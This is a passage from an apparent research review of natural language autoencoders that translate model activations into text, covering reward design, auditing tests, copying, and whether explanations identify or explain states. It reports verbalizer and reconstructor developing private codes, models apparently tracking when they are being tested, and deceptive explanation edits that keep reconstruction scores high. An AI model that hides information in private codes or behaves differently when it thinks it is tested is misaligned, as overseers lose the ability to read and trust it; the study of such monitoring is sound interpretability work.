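| None | 0 bits | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | 1 bit | 2 |
| "Right or up" | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| "Right" | 2 bits | 0 |

So "horizontal" is true and informative but gets no reward, while an equally informative statement gets a large one. Explained variance has a similar problem, as the background section described. It can rank codes differently from the number of bits they carry.

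Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA as a remedy. It gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the activation points right, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate moves it to (0.55, 0.5). An ideal reader with only the noisy copy would give "right" a probability of 51% and "up" 44%. Adding the statement "horizontal" raises the probability of "right" to over 95%. The statement now reduces the error, so it earns a reward.

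The full reward adds up these improvements over a range of noise levels. With ideal reconstructors, the total equals the information the text gives about the activation, apart from small losses at the two ends of the range. In the example, the total is about ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, which is the information "horizontal" gives.

The table compares the two kinds of reward on the same three models.

| Model | Reward | Source classified correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per text |
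|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in utility while producing fewer unsupported claims and clearer writing. This is some of the more encouraging evidence for rewarding information, since tighter estimates of mutual information had not produced better codes in Tschannen and colleagues' experiments. But even in the best result, 61% of claims were unsupported. The new reward isn't based on comparing claims with the source either, so it isn't obvious why false claims became rarer. Lek and colleagues also caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed.

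### When better reconstruction stopped helping

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked whether NLA texts help with auditing, that is, finding out things about a model that it won't or can't report. They studied Qwen3-8B, an open model. Some tests were about an author's traits, such as age or native language. Others were about whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, whether the NLA text revealed a secret word, or whether it mentioned a plausible method behind an answer to a math problem.

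The author tests are a clear example of usable information. Under almost all of 32 prompt wordings, Qwen identified the author's traits more accurately from NLA texts than from the document itself. The NLA texts were generated from Qwen's own activations on that document, so the gain must come from the information being easier for Qwen to use. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the document alone, so a stronger reader would benefit less.

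All the evaluations improved dramatically in the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but some scores levelled off and others fell. Bazzani and Mossing give three possible reasons why useful information might fail to appear in the texts:

- The activations may not contain it. Scores for the author's age and the influence of hints hardly moved after iteration 100, whatever the researchers changed.
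- The activations may contain it, but mentioning it does little for reconstruction. Scores on mathematics methods and on the period in which a book was written rose early and then declined, perhaps because other content that helped reconstruction more had taken its place.
- The reward may favour it, but the verbalizer may still be learning to express it. Scores for secret words, and for concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, kept improving for most of training.

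The second reason matters most for whether informative codes are more interpretable. The texts became more informative about the activation as a whole but less informative about particular things an auditor wanted to know.

A verbalizer can also improve reconstruction by copying. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its texts repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the source reached an explained variance of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token NLA. Much of a good score can therefore come from quoting the source, which tells a reader who already has it nothing new, although copying did not noticeably harm the auditing scores.

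After 500 ordinary iterations, Bazzani and Mossing trained for another 50 in which they also rewarded each text for accuracy, as scored by Opus 4.8. The claims became substantially more accurate, and performance clearly declined only in detecting added concepts.

In an earlier attempt, they had penalised false claims throughout training, and the explanations became vague. For example, one source text described a Korean language event with gift cards from Cornell. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is safer but not very useful. As Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it carries no information. A measure of truth therefore needs a measure of informativeness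 beside it, as the success rate did in the slider study.

### Picking out an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reward tests the wrong thing. They imagine an explanation claiming that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. The second claim, about what the state is for, earns reward only insofar as it improves the reconstruction. If the model were instead estimating the reader's social class, the second claim would be false, but the explanation could score just as well.

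The couplet experiment seems to count against this, because changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows only that the word picks out a state. Finding out what the state does took a separate experiment, which steered the model. They make the same point about a finding on safety tests. NLA texts often described a test scenario even when Claude's response never mentioned one, and did so more often on real tests than in ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference but argue that it could represent how artificial a prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested.

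The argument seems right about what a reconstruction score can prove, but it doesn't show that explanations of a state's purpose are usually wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score is somewhat related to truth. But the trend was noisy, and all the claims were about the input, so claims about purpose remain largely untested. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing each claim about purpose to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim should count as unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

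Denamganaï tested a similar distinction between identifying an activation and telling true accounts of it from false ones. The reader was an NLA's own reconstructor, which compared accounts of an activation with the activation itself. It rated the right account above one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons, but it rated the original account above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. The second result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is compatible with guessing. However, the verbalizer wrote the originals, which may also have contained false claims, so the test may not have strictly compared true accounts with false ones.

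*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably harmed reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test also usually missed a topic known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm, but masking their content words made reconstruction collapse. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend mainly on the general subject, while a reader might take the details just as seriously.

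### Training the model to be easier to read

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording but still responded to true claims. This resembles leakage in concept bottleneck models, since the words carry information other than what they mean to a reader.

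Dingeto's proposed solution, RECAP, changes the language model that the NLA describes. Researchers choose some content in advance, such as which of 64 words appeared recently, and add simple linear predictors of that content to a chosen layer. Training then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets how much the predictors matter. This makes the chosen content decodable, meaning that a new linear probe can recover it.

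On the artificial data, new NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, the gain was partial. The words that the verbalizer named as part of the recent text were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. Several attempts to close the remaining gap failed, even though a probe showed that the activations contained more of the words than the verbalizer named.

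Dingeto therefore recommends checking the text with the probe. The probe ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time on the RECAP model and 82% on the ordinary model. Dingeto also tested false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe still ranked true claims higher 95% of the time on the RECAP model, but only 51% on the ordinary model, about chance. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't protect against deliberately deceptive edits to an explanation.

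RECAP only protects content that somebody thought to designate, and only if the developer includes it in training. With 64 designated words, the increase in Pythia's language modelling loss was too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 words it was 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The designated content may also have little influence on the model. In one test, intervening on the activation that held it barely changed the model's behaviour.
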